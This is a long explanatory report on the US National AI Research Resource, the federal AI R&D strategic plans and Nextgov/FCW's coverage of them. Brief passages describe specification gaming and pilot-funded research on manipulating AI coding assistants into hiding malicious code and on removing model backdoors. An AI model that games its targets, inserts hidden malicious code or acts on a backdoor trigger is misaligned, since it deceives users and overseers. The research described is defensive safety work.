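# Nextgov/FCW's reporting on the National AI Research Resource and US federal AI research strategy

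## The task force that designed a National AI Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR, is a US government effort to give researchers, teachers and students a shared pool of computing, data, models, software and training for work on AI. Congress ordered a plan for it in a January 2021 law, a federal task force delivered the plan two years later, and a pilot opened in January 2024. Nextgov/FCW, a trade news outlet that covers federal technology, has reported on the project at several stages and on the wider federal strategy for AI research.

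### The outlet and the agencies

In its profile, Nextgov/FCW says it writes for the federal IT community about cybersecurity, AI, procurement and the legislation that affects them. Its owner, GovExec (2024), calls itself both a news organisation and a "sales and marketing intelligence company" for government leaders and contractors.

The double name comes from a merger announced in May 2023. FCW began in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal IT, and Nextgov has covered emerging technology in government since 2008. The two competed until September 2021, when GovExec bought FCW as part of a larger purchase from 1105 Media, according to Washington Technology's *NextGov, FCW to combine editorial operations* (2023). In *Combining FCW and Nextgov*, the merger announcement, Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023) argued that two titles no longer served readers because federal projects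 now cut across technology, policy and procurement. Nextgov published the article on the task force's final vote in January 2023, before the merger.

Most of Nextgov/FCW's coverage consists of news stories on single events. In January 2026, it added a weekly digest, *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026), because the newsroom saw a "deluge" of technology bills in Congress. The edition for the last week of April (*Tech bills of the week*, 2026) opened with the CREATE AI Act, a bill to write NAIRR into law.

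Two agencies are involved throughout: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which gives grants for university research in nearly every field outside medicine, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates research policy across agencies. Neither can create a large programme without Congress, which must pass two laws. An authorization law creates or permits the programme and often names a sum, but the money comes from a separate appropriation law, which may never pass.

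### The shortage of academic computing

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of calculation on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the cost rises steeply with the model's size. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force's final report, cited published estimates of about $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. Few university departments can pay to train a model that large, and the task force found that computing and data had become concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories.

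AI researchers go where the computing power is. Supporters of a national research cloud, writing in The Hill, noted that new AI PhDs had once split evenly between universities and industry but were now twice as likely to choose industry, where employers can direct or veto their research. Parker, the OSTP official who co-chaired the task force until August 2022, also argued that when only a narrow group can build AI systems, fewer perspectives go into them and existing inequalities are more likely to persist.

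### Mandate, members and two reports

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NSF, in consultation with OSTP, to set up a task force to study whether a National AI Research Resource was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for it. The roadmap had to cover nine topics, including ownership, governance, barriers to the use of government data, security, civil rights and long-term funding. The task force had no part in carrying out the roadmap and had to disband within 90 days of submitting it.

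The task force's 12 members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. Lynne Parker and later Tess DeBlanc-Knowles co-chaired it for OSTP, and Erwin Gianchandani and later Manish Parashar did so for NSF. The other members included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center and Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud. Stanzione and Moore came from the two obvious kinds of supplier, a university supercomputing centre and a commercial cloud company.

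The NAIRR Task Force (2022) published an interim report in May of that year, after seven public meetings and 84 responses to a request for comments. The report contained most of the eventual design, including a federation of existing and new facilities behind one web portal, with a non-governmental manager. It also proposed a board of governors, which the task force later dropped because two overseers might give the manager conflicting orders. Public interest in the draft was modest. A two-hour listening session in June 2022 ended after 55 minutes, when the eight people who wished to speak had finished.

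GovCon Wire's *White House Forms National AI Research Resource Task Force* gave November 2022 as the due date for the final report. The task force voted on the report on 13 January 2023, and the White House released it on 24 January.

### How the resource would work

Under the NAIRR Task Force's plan, Congress would fund one agency, the "administrative home", to pay for running the system, and other research agencies to pay for its computing and data. A majority of the task force chose NSF as the home, citing its ties to computer scientists and its experience with shared research computing. An NSF office of eight to ten federal staff would supervise daily operations. A steering committee would set strategy and approve the choice of suppliers. Its members would be deputy or assistant secretaries from the participating agencies, and its chair would be the head of the National AI Initiative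 Office in OSTP.

The task force considered leaving everything to one agency, which would have made responsibility clearer. It decided against this because a single agency would probably favour its own mission and neglect researchers funded by other agencies. The political drawback is that several agencies would each have to win money for NAIRR in their own budgets.

An outside organisation or consortium, chosen by competition, would serve as the operating entity. It would run the portal, write the policies, support users and allocate computing time. University centres, federal laboratories and companies, known as resource providers, would operate the machines. Boards for science, technology and ethics and a committee of users would advise the operating entity, and an independent evaluator would report on its performance every year.

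Researchers would receive credits that they could exchange for computing time or storage. A funding agency could award credits from its own quota, for instance as part of a research grant. Researchers could also apply to the operating entity, which would review larger requests more closely. Staff would decide within two weeks on small requests, worth about $1,000 or enough for one class for a semester. For large research projects, researchers would submit a full proposal, including an estimate of the computing required, to quarterly panels of other researchers.

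Universities, non-profits, government agencies, and startups or small businesses with federal grants would all qualify. Other private researchers would get limited access, for work in the public interest. (In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), the institute's policy director, Russell Wald, applied that limit to the small businesses as well, which is a misreading.)

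The plan has two security zones. NAIRR-Open would serve classrooms and open research through a single login. NAIRR-Secure would hold sensitive material, such as health records and confidential federal data, in closed environments run by a specialised provider. Both would follow the "Five Safes", an existing framework with separate checks on projects, people, settings, data and outputs. The task force expected only open data to be ready at the start, because the legal work on sensitive data takes longer.

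Ethics review would cover both the research and the resources. The operating entity and its ethics board would draft criteria on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, which the operating entity would publish after the steering committee reviewed them. Users would take training every year, and a public register would list each project with its data and methods. Stanford HAI's Wald liked the arrangement because it offers researchers something they need in return for good practice. His colleague Jennifer King wanted to know how NAIRR would protect people whose information appears in government records, and who would check that the resulting models did not create new privacy risks.

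### The timetable

The NAIRR Task Force divided the work into four phases:

1. In the first 12 months, Congress authorizes and funds NAIRR, the agencies set up the steering committee and the NSF office, and that office runs the competition for an operating entity.
2. The operating entity hires staff, forms its boards, writes policies and helps to run the first competition for resource providers.
3. Researchers get a first working service within nine months of the operating entity's award, and no later than month 21.
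4. NAIRR moves to steady operation, with new providers joining every two years.

NSF had the option of opening a pilot on existing machines in the meantime, and it carried out that part first.

The initial service would offer 48 to 60 million hours on four-GPU computers, enough to give 50,000 people about 1,000 hours each. Full capacity would be three times that. The task force also wanted at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

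It was less clear about when NAIRR would be complete. Its description of the pilot has the full system running "in year 2", while the main timetable puts steady operation "by the fourth year". Part of the gap arises because the pilot passage counts from year 0, with the first service in "late year 1", so its year 2 is the third year. But the purchasing schedule runs later than both dates. Each competition would buy about a third of the final capacity, and the task force expected agencies to have funded the full set of resources only three years after the first service opened, nearly five years after the program's launch.

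### The $2.6 billion

| Budget line | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The budget lines add up to $2.65 billion, which the NAIRR Task Force gave as roughly $2.6 billion, in 2022 dollars. About 85 percent, or $2.25 billion, would go to resource providers in three rounds. Agencies would commit $750 million to a new group of providers every two years, in six-year awards. No award could exceed $200 million, of which about $90 million would buy equipment and $110 million would run it.

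The operating entity's usual $60 million a year consists of $15 million each for user support, technical development, and governance and other costs, plus $10 million for the portal and $5 million for data. Setting up the portal and data services adds $10 million in the first year. The report's summary has a slightly different range, $55 million to $65 million a year, and Federal News Network reported that range.

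To reach the total, the task force took what one agency had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and adjusted it for demand the agency could not meet. This came to just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand users. The task force then allowed for growth in the field. But at the historical rate, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people over six years, and the plan aims to serve 150,000. Falling GPU prices, which the estimate leaves out, might account for some of the difference, but the report includes no calculation that explains it.

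The task force also drafted a bill for Congress authorizing $440 million a year from 2023 to 2028. Even if Congress had passed the bill unchanged, it would still have had to appropriate the money before anyone could spend it.

### Nextgov's article on the vote

Nextgov/FCW's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* covered the meeting of 13 January 2023, so its readers had the outline of the plan before the report came out. Its summary of the structure holds up well. The reporter explained the roles of NSF and the other agencies, listed who could use NAIRR, described both ways of getting an allocation, and covered security and ethics. The reporter also made clear that outside providers would own most of the resource, which is important for an audience that includes contractors.

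Nextgov/FCW covered the funding in one sentence, reporting that NAIRR should have $2.6 billion over six years for providers, the operating entity and evaluation. It did not report how the money would be divided, or that most of it would have to pass through the budgets of several agencies. Federal News Network did report, on the day of release, that most of the funding would go to multiple agencies.

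Nextgov/FCW wrote that the task force expected NAIRR to be "fully operational by year two", which matches the wording of the report's passage on the pilot. Most readers would take this to mean two years from the start, when the plan called for little more than a first service. The article left out the 21-month target, which is the more useful date.

The article's launch date of July 2021 is a smaller error with a traceable cause, and June is the better date. NSF gives June 2021, and the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) is dated 10 June. But the members first met on 28 July to "launch the work", according to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021), and the final report gives June in one appendix and July in another. The article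 also appears to confuse the user committee with the report's science board, since its description of a committee with private-sector and large-infrastructure representatives fits the board much more closely.

Nextgov/FCW quoted only NSF's director and a co-chair of the task force. Its coverage gave no indication that anyone opposed the idea.

### The objection about cloud companies

Opposition had been public for more than a year. In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, responded to the task force's first request for comments by urging it to recommend against shared computing infrastructure. FedScoop covered the submission in *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

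The institutes argued that, for the near future, only the big technology companies could provide computing on the scale that NAIRR's backers had in mind, so the government would end up licensing it from them. Public money would then enlarge the companies whose dominance was the reason for the project. Researchers would also come to depend on those companies' software and working environments, and regulators would find the companies harder to restrain. As evidence, the institutes cited one of the backers, Stanford HAI director John Etchemendy, who had called building a supercomputer centre "a huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, to research on AI's social effects and to public control over the technology.

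Supporters disputed different parts of this argument. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, disagreed that the companies were dominant. It said Amazon, Google and Microsoft held only about 10 percent of the market for high-performance and AI computing, which it considered the relevant market. The article in The Hill accepted that private companies already dominated AI research but argued that they would dominate it further without a public alternative.

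The task force heard from the critics. Its members consulted experts including a researcher from AI Now, and the founder of Data & Society spoke at a public meeting. The final report does not rebut the critics directly, but its proposed design partly addresses their concerns. The task force called for a mix of university, federal and commercial machines, with at least six awards in each round and eventually at least 18 providers. It also proposed a standard open-source software environment across all of them, which would make it easier for researchers to move their work between providers.

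How far this meets the objection depends on the mix of federal and commercial computing, which the task force left to the outcome of the competitions. The operating entity was to negotiate discounted contracts with public cloud companies from the start. The mix matters for cost as well as corporate power. Stanford HAI's Wald, a supporter of NAIRR, cited his institute's research finding that federal computing in continuous use costs a seventh as much as commercial cloud credits, and he wanted the resource to shift towards federal machines over time. Sarah Myers West of AI Now was still making her institute's case in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), after the pilot had opened.

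The award rules would have allowed the result she and her colleagues feared. Three cloud companies could each have won the maximum award of $200 million, leaving everyone else $150 million of a $750 million round.

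## The 2023 National AI R&D Strategic Plan and what followed it

The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan covers which AI research the government should support, a broader subject than the single shared resource that the NAIRR Task Force designed. The first edition came out in 2016 and an update followed in 2019. The White House released the third edition on 23 May 2023, four months after the task force's final report.

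Officials from many agencies write the plan together. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) credits 27 writers, 10 of them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The council coordinates science policy across agencies, and OSTP's director chairs its AI committee. Gianchandani and DeBlanc-Knowles, who had helped lead the task force, also co-chaired the council's subcommittee on machine learning.

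The plan guides agencies but gives them no money, and it leaves regulation to other documents. OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, gave agencies more direct budget instructions in a separate memo. They told agencies to make trustworthy AI a research priority for fiscal year 2024.

To track progress, the National Science and Technology Council proposed mostly simple counts, such as dollars spent on AI research, scholarships awarded and testbeds available. Three of the measures cover NAIRR's funding, active users and datasets. No measure tracks safety or ethics research separately, so an agency could do well on all of them while neglecting both.

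### From seven strategies to nine

The 2016 plan had seven strategies. The 2019 update added one on public-private partnerships, and the 2023 update added one on international collaboration. The full list is now:

1. Make long-term investments in fundamental and responsible AI research.
2. Develop effective ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address AI's ethical, legal and social effects.
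4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI systems with standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand what the national AI research workforce needs.
8. Expand public-private partnerships.
9. Take a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration.

Apart from the ninth strategy, the update revises the two earlier editions and reuses text from both. The National Science and Technology Council judged the 2019 strategies still broadly valid. OSTP had asked for public comments in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and received more than 60, most of which raised ethics or safety. In the final text, the council responded to later developments in generative AI. It mentioned GPT-4, then about two months old, and called for research into how such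 models work and how to reduce their fabrications and harmful biases.

### Ethics and safety

Under Strategy 3, the National Science and Technology Council wanted researchers to build rights and values into AI systems from the start, instead of only studying the effects afterwards. It divided explaining a model into two problems: working out how the model reaches its outputs, which is technical, and helping a particular user understand them, which also takes research on communication. The council wanted measures of fairness, privacy and bias, though it acknowledged that some well-known mathematical definitions of bias lead to conflicting recommendations.

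Several of the proposals borrowed from medicine. Ethics boards could review AI research for possible harm, and AI products could go through trials and monitoring similar to those for drugs. The council also called for research on how AI changes workplaces, whether poorer communities share in its benefits, and how to counter deepfakes and the manipulation of social media.

Strategy 4, on safety and security, is the shortest of the nine at two pages. The National Science and Technology Council defined safety as limiting new harm from a system and security as monitoring the system's integrity. The central problem is deciding how much testing a system needs before release when it may behave unpredictably and nobody can fully explain it. The council's suggestions included formal verification (mathematical proof that software stays within set limits), methods for testing systems with many interacting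 parts, and tools that would let outside researchers examine very large models. Its security concerns were corrupted training data, imperceptibly altered inputs, and flaws in the few software tools that most developers share.

One paragraph deals with long-term risks, including "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly capable as a person), which might arise from systems that modify themselves. Another risk is specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task its designers intended. The council wrote that such risks were hard to quantify and needed more research, but set out no programme for it.

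### Data, computing and foreign partners

The plan addresses NAIRR in Strategy 5, where the National Science and Technology Council pointed to the task force's roadmap as the way to widen access to computing. Most of the council's additions concern data and testing. Researchers who want government data face different rules at each agency, so the council suggested common agreements and templates. It also wanted more federal testing facilities, because companies often give the public no way to test their systems and few institutions can afford to test large models on their own. It cited the example of NIST's facial recognition testing, which measures the accuracy of companies' private algorithms.

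In the new ninth strategy, on international cooperation, the council called for joint research, common standards and exchanges of researchers. It cited existing agreements with Australia on trustworthy AI and with the European Commission on uses such as weather forecasting and electricity grids. It also suggested helping countries with little AI research to build capacity. But it told agencies to consider the risks of working with countries that do not share democratic values, and it wanted allies to help keep advanced AI tools from adversaries.

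### Nextgov/FCW's article on the release

Nextgov/FCW covered the plan the day it came out. Kelley (2023), in *White House Releases New AI National Frameworks, Educator Recommendations*, presented it as one of three announcements, along with an Education Department report on AI in schools and a request for comments on a broader National AI Strategy. The article covers the day's news reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the plan.

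Kelley listed seven of the nine strategies, leaving out the one on safety and security and the one on standards and benchmarks. She wrote that the plan would invest in "safe-by-design" systems, but not that safety had its own strategy. Both omissions were odd for an outlet that covers cybersecurity and procurement. She also misdescribed Strategy 3 as compiling "a definitive list" of risks and benefits, when the council had called for research to understand and reduce the risks.

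The article also gave little sense of what was new. The White House fact sheet described the plan as the first update since 2019, but Kelley called it a new roadmap and did not mention that eight of the strategies were already in place. AP's *White House unveils new efforts to guide federally backed research* (2023) was clearer, describing a "tweak" to the 2019 plan that put more emphasis on work with allies.

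### The cancelled NSF grants

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in April NSF began cancelling grants, some of them on subjects that the 2023 plan had singled out. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025), which took its figures from a spreadsheet the outlet had obtained, the first round ended about 430 grants worth $328 million. The cancelled grants included work on deepfake detection, AI, election security and access to science for underrepresented groups.

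Six people told Nextgov/FCW that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, had been at NSF since 14 April. Several blamed DOGE for the cuts, but they spoke anonymously, and one relied on reports from others and on the timing. DOGE publicly praised the cancellations, which it put at 402 grants and $233 million in savings. The article did not explain why the two sets of figures differed.

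NSF declined to comment to the outlet but published its reasons in *Updates on Priorities* (2025). In it, director Sethuraman Panchanathan wrote on 18 April that efforts to broaden participation "should not preference some groups at the expense of others". The agency would also stop supporting research that aimed to combat misinformation and could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. Panchanathan, who had co-chaired the committee that issued the 2023 plan, resigned on 24 April.

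Nextgov/FCW reported that NSF normally looks for a breach of the terms before ending a grant, and that the researcher can appeal. NSF said it was not accusing the researchers whose grants it ended of any breach, so they had no grounds for an appeal.

Nextgov/FCW did not count AI grants separately, so it is hard to tell how much AI research NSF cut. NSF said AI remained a priority, which suggests that grants were cut more for their connection to misinformation or diversity than for their connection to AI. Consistent with this, Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in The New York Times that Casey Fiesler, of the University of Colorado Boulder, had lost a grant on AI literacy without official explanation. Fiesler suspected that the word "misinformation" in the project summary was the reason. NSF says it has no list of words to avoid.

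Doyle (2025), in *National Science Foundation accelerates purge of research grants*, reported another 701 grant terminations on 25 April. By 21 May, the list included 800 grants in science education and nearly 300 in the social and behavioural sciences, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations*. A federal court in California issued an injunction on 23 June that reinstated some awards.

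### The search for a successor

On 29 April 2025, NSF asked the public, on OSTP's behalf, how to rewrite the 2023 plan. *Request for Information* (2025) gave the goal as making the United States "the unrivaled world leader in artificial intelligence" and listed economic competitiveness, national security and "human flourishing" among the reasons. The Biden administration had also wanted American leadership, but it wrote in the 2023 plan that to seize AI's opportunities, "the Nation must first work to manage its risks".

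Both administrations argued that government should pay for research that companies neglect, but the 2023 plan emphasised ways to reduce AI's risks, while the 2025 notice emphasised new algorithms and hardware, national security and scientific discovery. The notice's examples include "standards, security and reliability", but the word "safety" does not appear. The examples were not exhaustive, so the omission shows a change of emphasis and not a decision to stop safety research.

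NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published the responses on 11 June 2025 in *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. The new plan was not yet out, and no finished version is known as of early December 2026.

The administration intended the successor to match its AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* says the Action Plan treats AI as a matter of national competitiveness and emphasizes innovation, infrastructure and international engagement. OSTP coordinated the work, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

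### AI as a tool for science

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which focuses more on using AI for science than on studying AI itself. Kratsios (2026) writes in *Science: A New Golden Age* that it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The mission is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, AI models, instruments and data, and apply them to problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors.

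OSTP director Kratsios's report of 21 July 2026 covers all of federal science. He argues that research has become slow and bureaucratic, that industry now pays for far more of it than government does, and that AI will speed up discovery only if scientific institutions change. Eos, a science news magazine, summarised the recommendations as more money for AI, closer ties with industry and a rebuilt system of research funding.

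The report came with a budget memo from Kratsios and OMB's director, Russell Vought, which gives it more practical weight than the 2023 plan had alone. Agencies are to consider the memo in their fiscal year 2028 budget requests, though Congress still decides what they can spend. They also had 90 days to submit action plans, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science* (2026).

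The memo's section on AI has four priorities: AI as an instrument of discovery, AI models for particular sciences, scientific data, and automated laboratories. None of them is research on the safety of AI systems. Kratsios calls for better verification, but mainly of scientific results, so that AI does not learn from bad research. The 2023 plan focused more on the harm that an AI system might do to people who use it or are affected by its decisions. But under the memo, agencies should also favour AI work that industry is unlikely to do on its own, which could include some safety research.

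The two administrations are much closer on computing. Kratsios and Vought want single portals, common software across facilities and simpler applications for students and small teams, all similar to the NAIRR design. The task force had left the question of commercial suppliers to its competitions, but Kratsios and Vought say agencies should buy commercial computing where it is cost-effective and meets researchers' needs. They want federal computing to provide what the market does not, such as secure data centres and specialised chips.

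## The NAIRR pilot and its conversion into a lasting programme

Congress did not act on the NAIRR Task Force's plan in 2023, so the first working version of NAIRR came from the White House. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot using federal and private contributions. NSF gathered agencies, universities and companies on 7 November to design the pilot. In December, Katie Antypas, director of NSF's research computing office, told reporters that it was "initially going to be modest", according to GovCIO's *NSF to Launch National AI Research Resource Pilot in January*.

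NSF opened the pilot on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners. NSF planned the pilot as a two-year "proof of concept" to help attract the investment needed for the full resource. Its four parts covered open research, secure work with sensitive data, shared software and teaching.

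### What the partners gave

The outside partners gave services, not cash. NVIDIA's $30 million was the largest gift with a stated value. It included $24 million of computing on the company's DGX Cloud, along with training workshops and software licences for national supercomputing centres. Microsoft gave $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud and access to AI models, including some of OpenAI's.

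FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reported at the launch that several companies had decided what researchers could use their gifts for. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 more for applied research and courses at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic gave 10 climate researchers access to its Claude model.

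Federal agencies supplied most of what researchers could use at first. *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot* (Taylor, 2024) lists the computing available at launch, all of it at national laboratories and publicly funded university centres.

### One project's route through the pilot

Anyone can use the open datasets and models on the pilot's website. Researchers have to apply for computing time and for access to some commercial models, according to Axios' *NSF launches AI research hub* (2024). One applicant, a University of Michigan team, wanted to use AI to find better materials for storing energy.

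Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot write a proposal of up to three pages covering the scientific goal, the computing and storage required, the team's experience and any help the team will need. They also name a preferred machine and an alternative. Staff from the participating sites then judge whether the project fits the call's theme, is feasible and ready to start, and needs advanced computing. The task force had wanted panels of other researchers to review large requests. Successful teams must make their results public.

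Under the first call, reviewers made decisions every two weeks and expected projects to finish within six months. A standing call replaced it on 6 May 2024, with monthly reviews and 12-month allocations. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* says applicants who apply by the 15th will get a decision by the end of that month, but the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the end of the following month. Applicants can ask for as much computing as they like.

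Company resources became available with the May call, so the Michigan team presumably applied under it. Bates reports in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* that by October 2024 the team was using NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, Azure and OpenAI's models. NVIDIA gives each project it supports at least four of its DGX computers for a month or more, with technical help. The Michigan team received a cluster with 40 GPUs and also used 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a federal supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Forty GPUs running continuously provide about 29,000 GPU-hours a month, so the team did most of its computing on Polaris unless it kept the cluster for about seven months.

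The team produced MIST, a family of models that predict molecular properties. NVIDIA says the models match or beat the best existing ones on a range of chemistry benchmarks, though the company has an interest in the success of work done on its hardware.

NSF has since added quicker and more specialised ways to apply. A researcher can send a short "start-up" request for a capped amount of computing and get an award within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). The task force had proposed the same time limit for small requests. In a "deep partnership", researchers work closely with a company on a project in an area that interests the company, and deadlines and review times vary by company.

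### Safety research

The first call gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The topics included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, protecting them from attack and ensuring that they "obey safety guarantees". Reviewers would consider other subjects, including healthcare and the environment, only "secondarily".

The resulting awards were more mixed than this suggests. The first 35 projects included work on language model safety and privacy, but also on permafrost, aquatic science and agricultural pests, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). The department did not say how many projects fell under each theme, so the share that went to safety is unknown. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) lists safety as one of five subject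 areas in the call that opened the same day, alongside cancer treatment and advanced manufacturing.

At least two of the safety projects have produced findings. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into hiding malicious code in output that looked normal. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, they identified a new kind of risk, in which the attacker targets the assistant instead of the software it writes. NSF did not say how often the attack worked.

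A University of Washington project studied how to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its paper, "Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective", reports that how well backdoors can be removed depends on the task used in the model's initial training.

The pilot also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, a facility that will let researchers inspect and alter the internal workings of very large models. Few universities could run such models themselves, so this kind of safety research needs shared computing.

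### Demand, and how many projects there are

NSF expected to support 25 to 50 projects at first. By May 2024, reviewers had approved 50, but the agency had enough computing for only 35. "There is so much need," NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said at the time, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

By early 2025, researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours, according to *One Year In*, an account by OpenMined, one of the pilot's non-profit partners. About 69 percent of the requests came from R1 universities, which have the most research activity, and 22 percent from other universities and colleges. The pilot was meant to help institutions with little computing of their own, so this was a weak result, although researchers at R1 universities can also lack GPUs.

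In April 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. That is an approval rate of less than 60 percent, though some requests may still have been under review.

Later totals range from just over 400 to about 900, mainly because they date from different times. The highest is in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement.

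| Date | Count | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 150 | Bates | Awards for research and education |
| April 2025 | 350 | Antypas | Approved projects |
| September 2025 | Over 400 | NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) | Research teams and educators |
| March 2026 | More than 600 | NSF | Research teams, with 6,000 students counted separately |
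| June 2026 | Over 700 | NVIDIA | Projects across the whole pilot, not only those using NVIDIA's gift |
| September 2026 | Over 800 | NSF | Research projects |
| September 2026 | About 900 | Bruch | Research teams and educators |

The figures of 600, 700 and 800 therefore describe a growing number of research projects. The 900 also includes educators, who receive resources for their classes, which probably explains most of the gap between the two September 2026 figures. However, NSF uses the terms loosely and has called the same total of 600 both "research projects" and "research teams".

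These numbers do not measure how much computing a project received or what it achieved. They are also small compared with the task force's aim of serving 150,000 people.

### Size and dependence on companies

AI Now and Data & Society objected in 2021 that a shared resource would make researchers depend on big technology companies, and the pilot is a first test of that objection. A related concern is that donations are too small.

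The concern about size is easier to confirm. NSF gives dollar values for seven of the outside gifts, which total at most $57 million. The task force wanted $750 million for resource providers in each two-year round. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the federal supercomputers and gifts with no stated price, such as a million GPU-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park. But those would have to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to close the gap.

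The evidence on the pilot's dependence on companies is mixed. The first 35 projects all used machines supported by NSF or the Energy Department. By the end of March 2025, Antypas counted 266 projects on agency resources and 172 on industry resources, with some using both. But the largest computing awards came through industry and the Energy Department, so researchers with the most ambitious projects have fewer alternatives if a company withdraws.

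Companies also influence the research agenda when they attach conditions. OpenAI's credits, for example, are useful for safety research, but outside researchers who use them rely on the company for access to the models they want to evaluate. Contributions are voluntary, so a company could decline to renew them.

NSF replies that the partnership gives researchers "a much richer array of resources and expertise" than public facilities could alone. Antypas reported that researchers were using 80 percent of the partners' resources. This is a good argument for including companies, since no public centre could offer the newest commercial models, but it does not cover what happens if the companies leave.

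The best protection is more public computing, and NSF is building some. Horizon, a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, should have 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, NSF's largest system in 2024. It is part of a facility costing about $457 million that is due to open in fiscal year 2027.

### How the pilot outlived the order

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The pilot continued because NSF had launched it a year earlier, as the order instructed, and the pilot relied on existing computing programmes and voluntary gifts, which the revocation did not cancel.

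The new administration then adopted the project. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a "lean and sustainable" organisation to operate NAIRR, and on 2 September 2025 NSF invited proposals for one. NSF now described NAIRR mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI, whereas it had earlier emphasised responsible AI and wider access. Safety is still part of the programme, as one of NAIRR's four goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust".

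NSF offered one award of up to $35 million over as many as five years. Universities, non-profits, companies and federal laboratories could apply, but the leaders had to come from at most two institutions. Proposals were due on 4 February 2026, just after the pilot's original two years ended. NSF kept the pilot running in the meantime.

### The Operations Center

On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego centre, is the director of the Operations Center. Michael Norman of UC San Diego and Dan Stanzione of UT Austin served on the task force.

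The Operations Center will:

- coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that provide resources;
- bring computing, data, models and software together;
- build and run a single national portal;
- train and support users;
- set up a user forum, with an elected chair and board;
- take over suitable functions from the pilot; and
- identify what prevents researchers, teachers and students from using AI.

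The handover will be gradual. The new portal should replace the pilot's website within 12 months of the award. By then the Operations Center must also submit a plan for allocations and user support, which other teams handle for now. It has 24 months to complete the transition, after which NSF will review its performance. NSF could renew the award for another five years if the work goes well and money is available.

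The Operations Center is close to the operating entity that the task force proposed, but has less authority. It will not run competitions to select resource providers. NSF also did not include ethics review among the center's duties, although the task force wanted the operating entity to manage it. At the pilot's launch, Antypas said NSF would create an external ethics committee to advise on standards for datasets. Under the 2025 call, NSF "may" appoint an advisory board or an evaluator for NAIRR as a whole, whereas the task force wanted an independent evaluation every year.

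### What $35 million buys

The Operations Center's award averages $7 million a year. That is about a ninth of the average of $62 million a year that the task force budgeted for the operating entity over the first five years.

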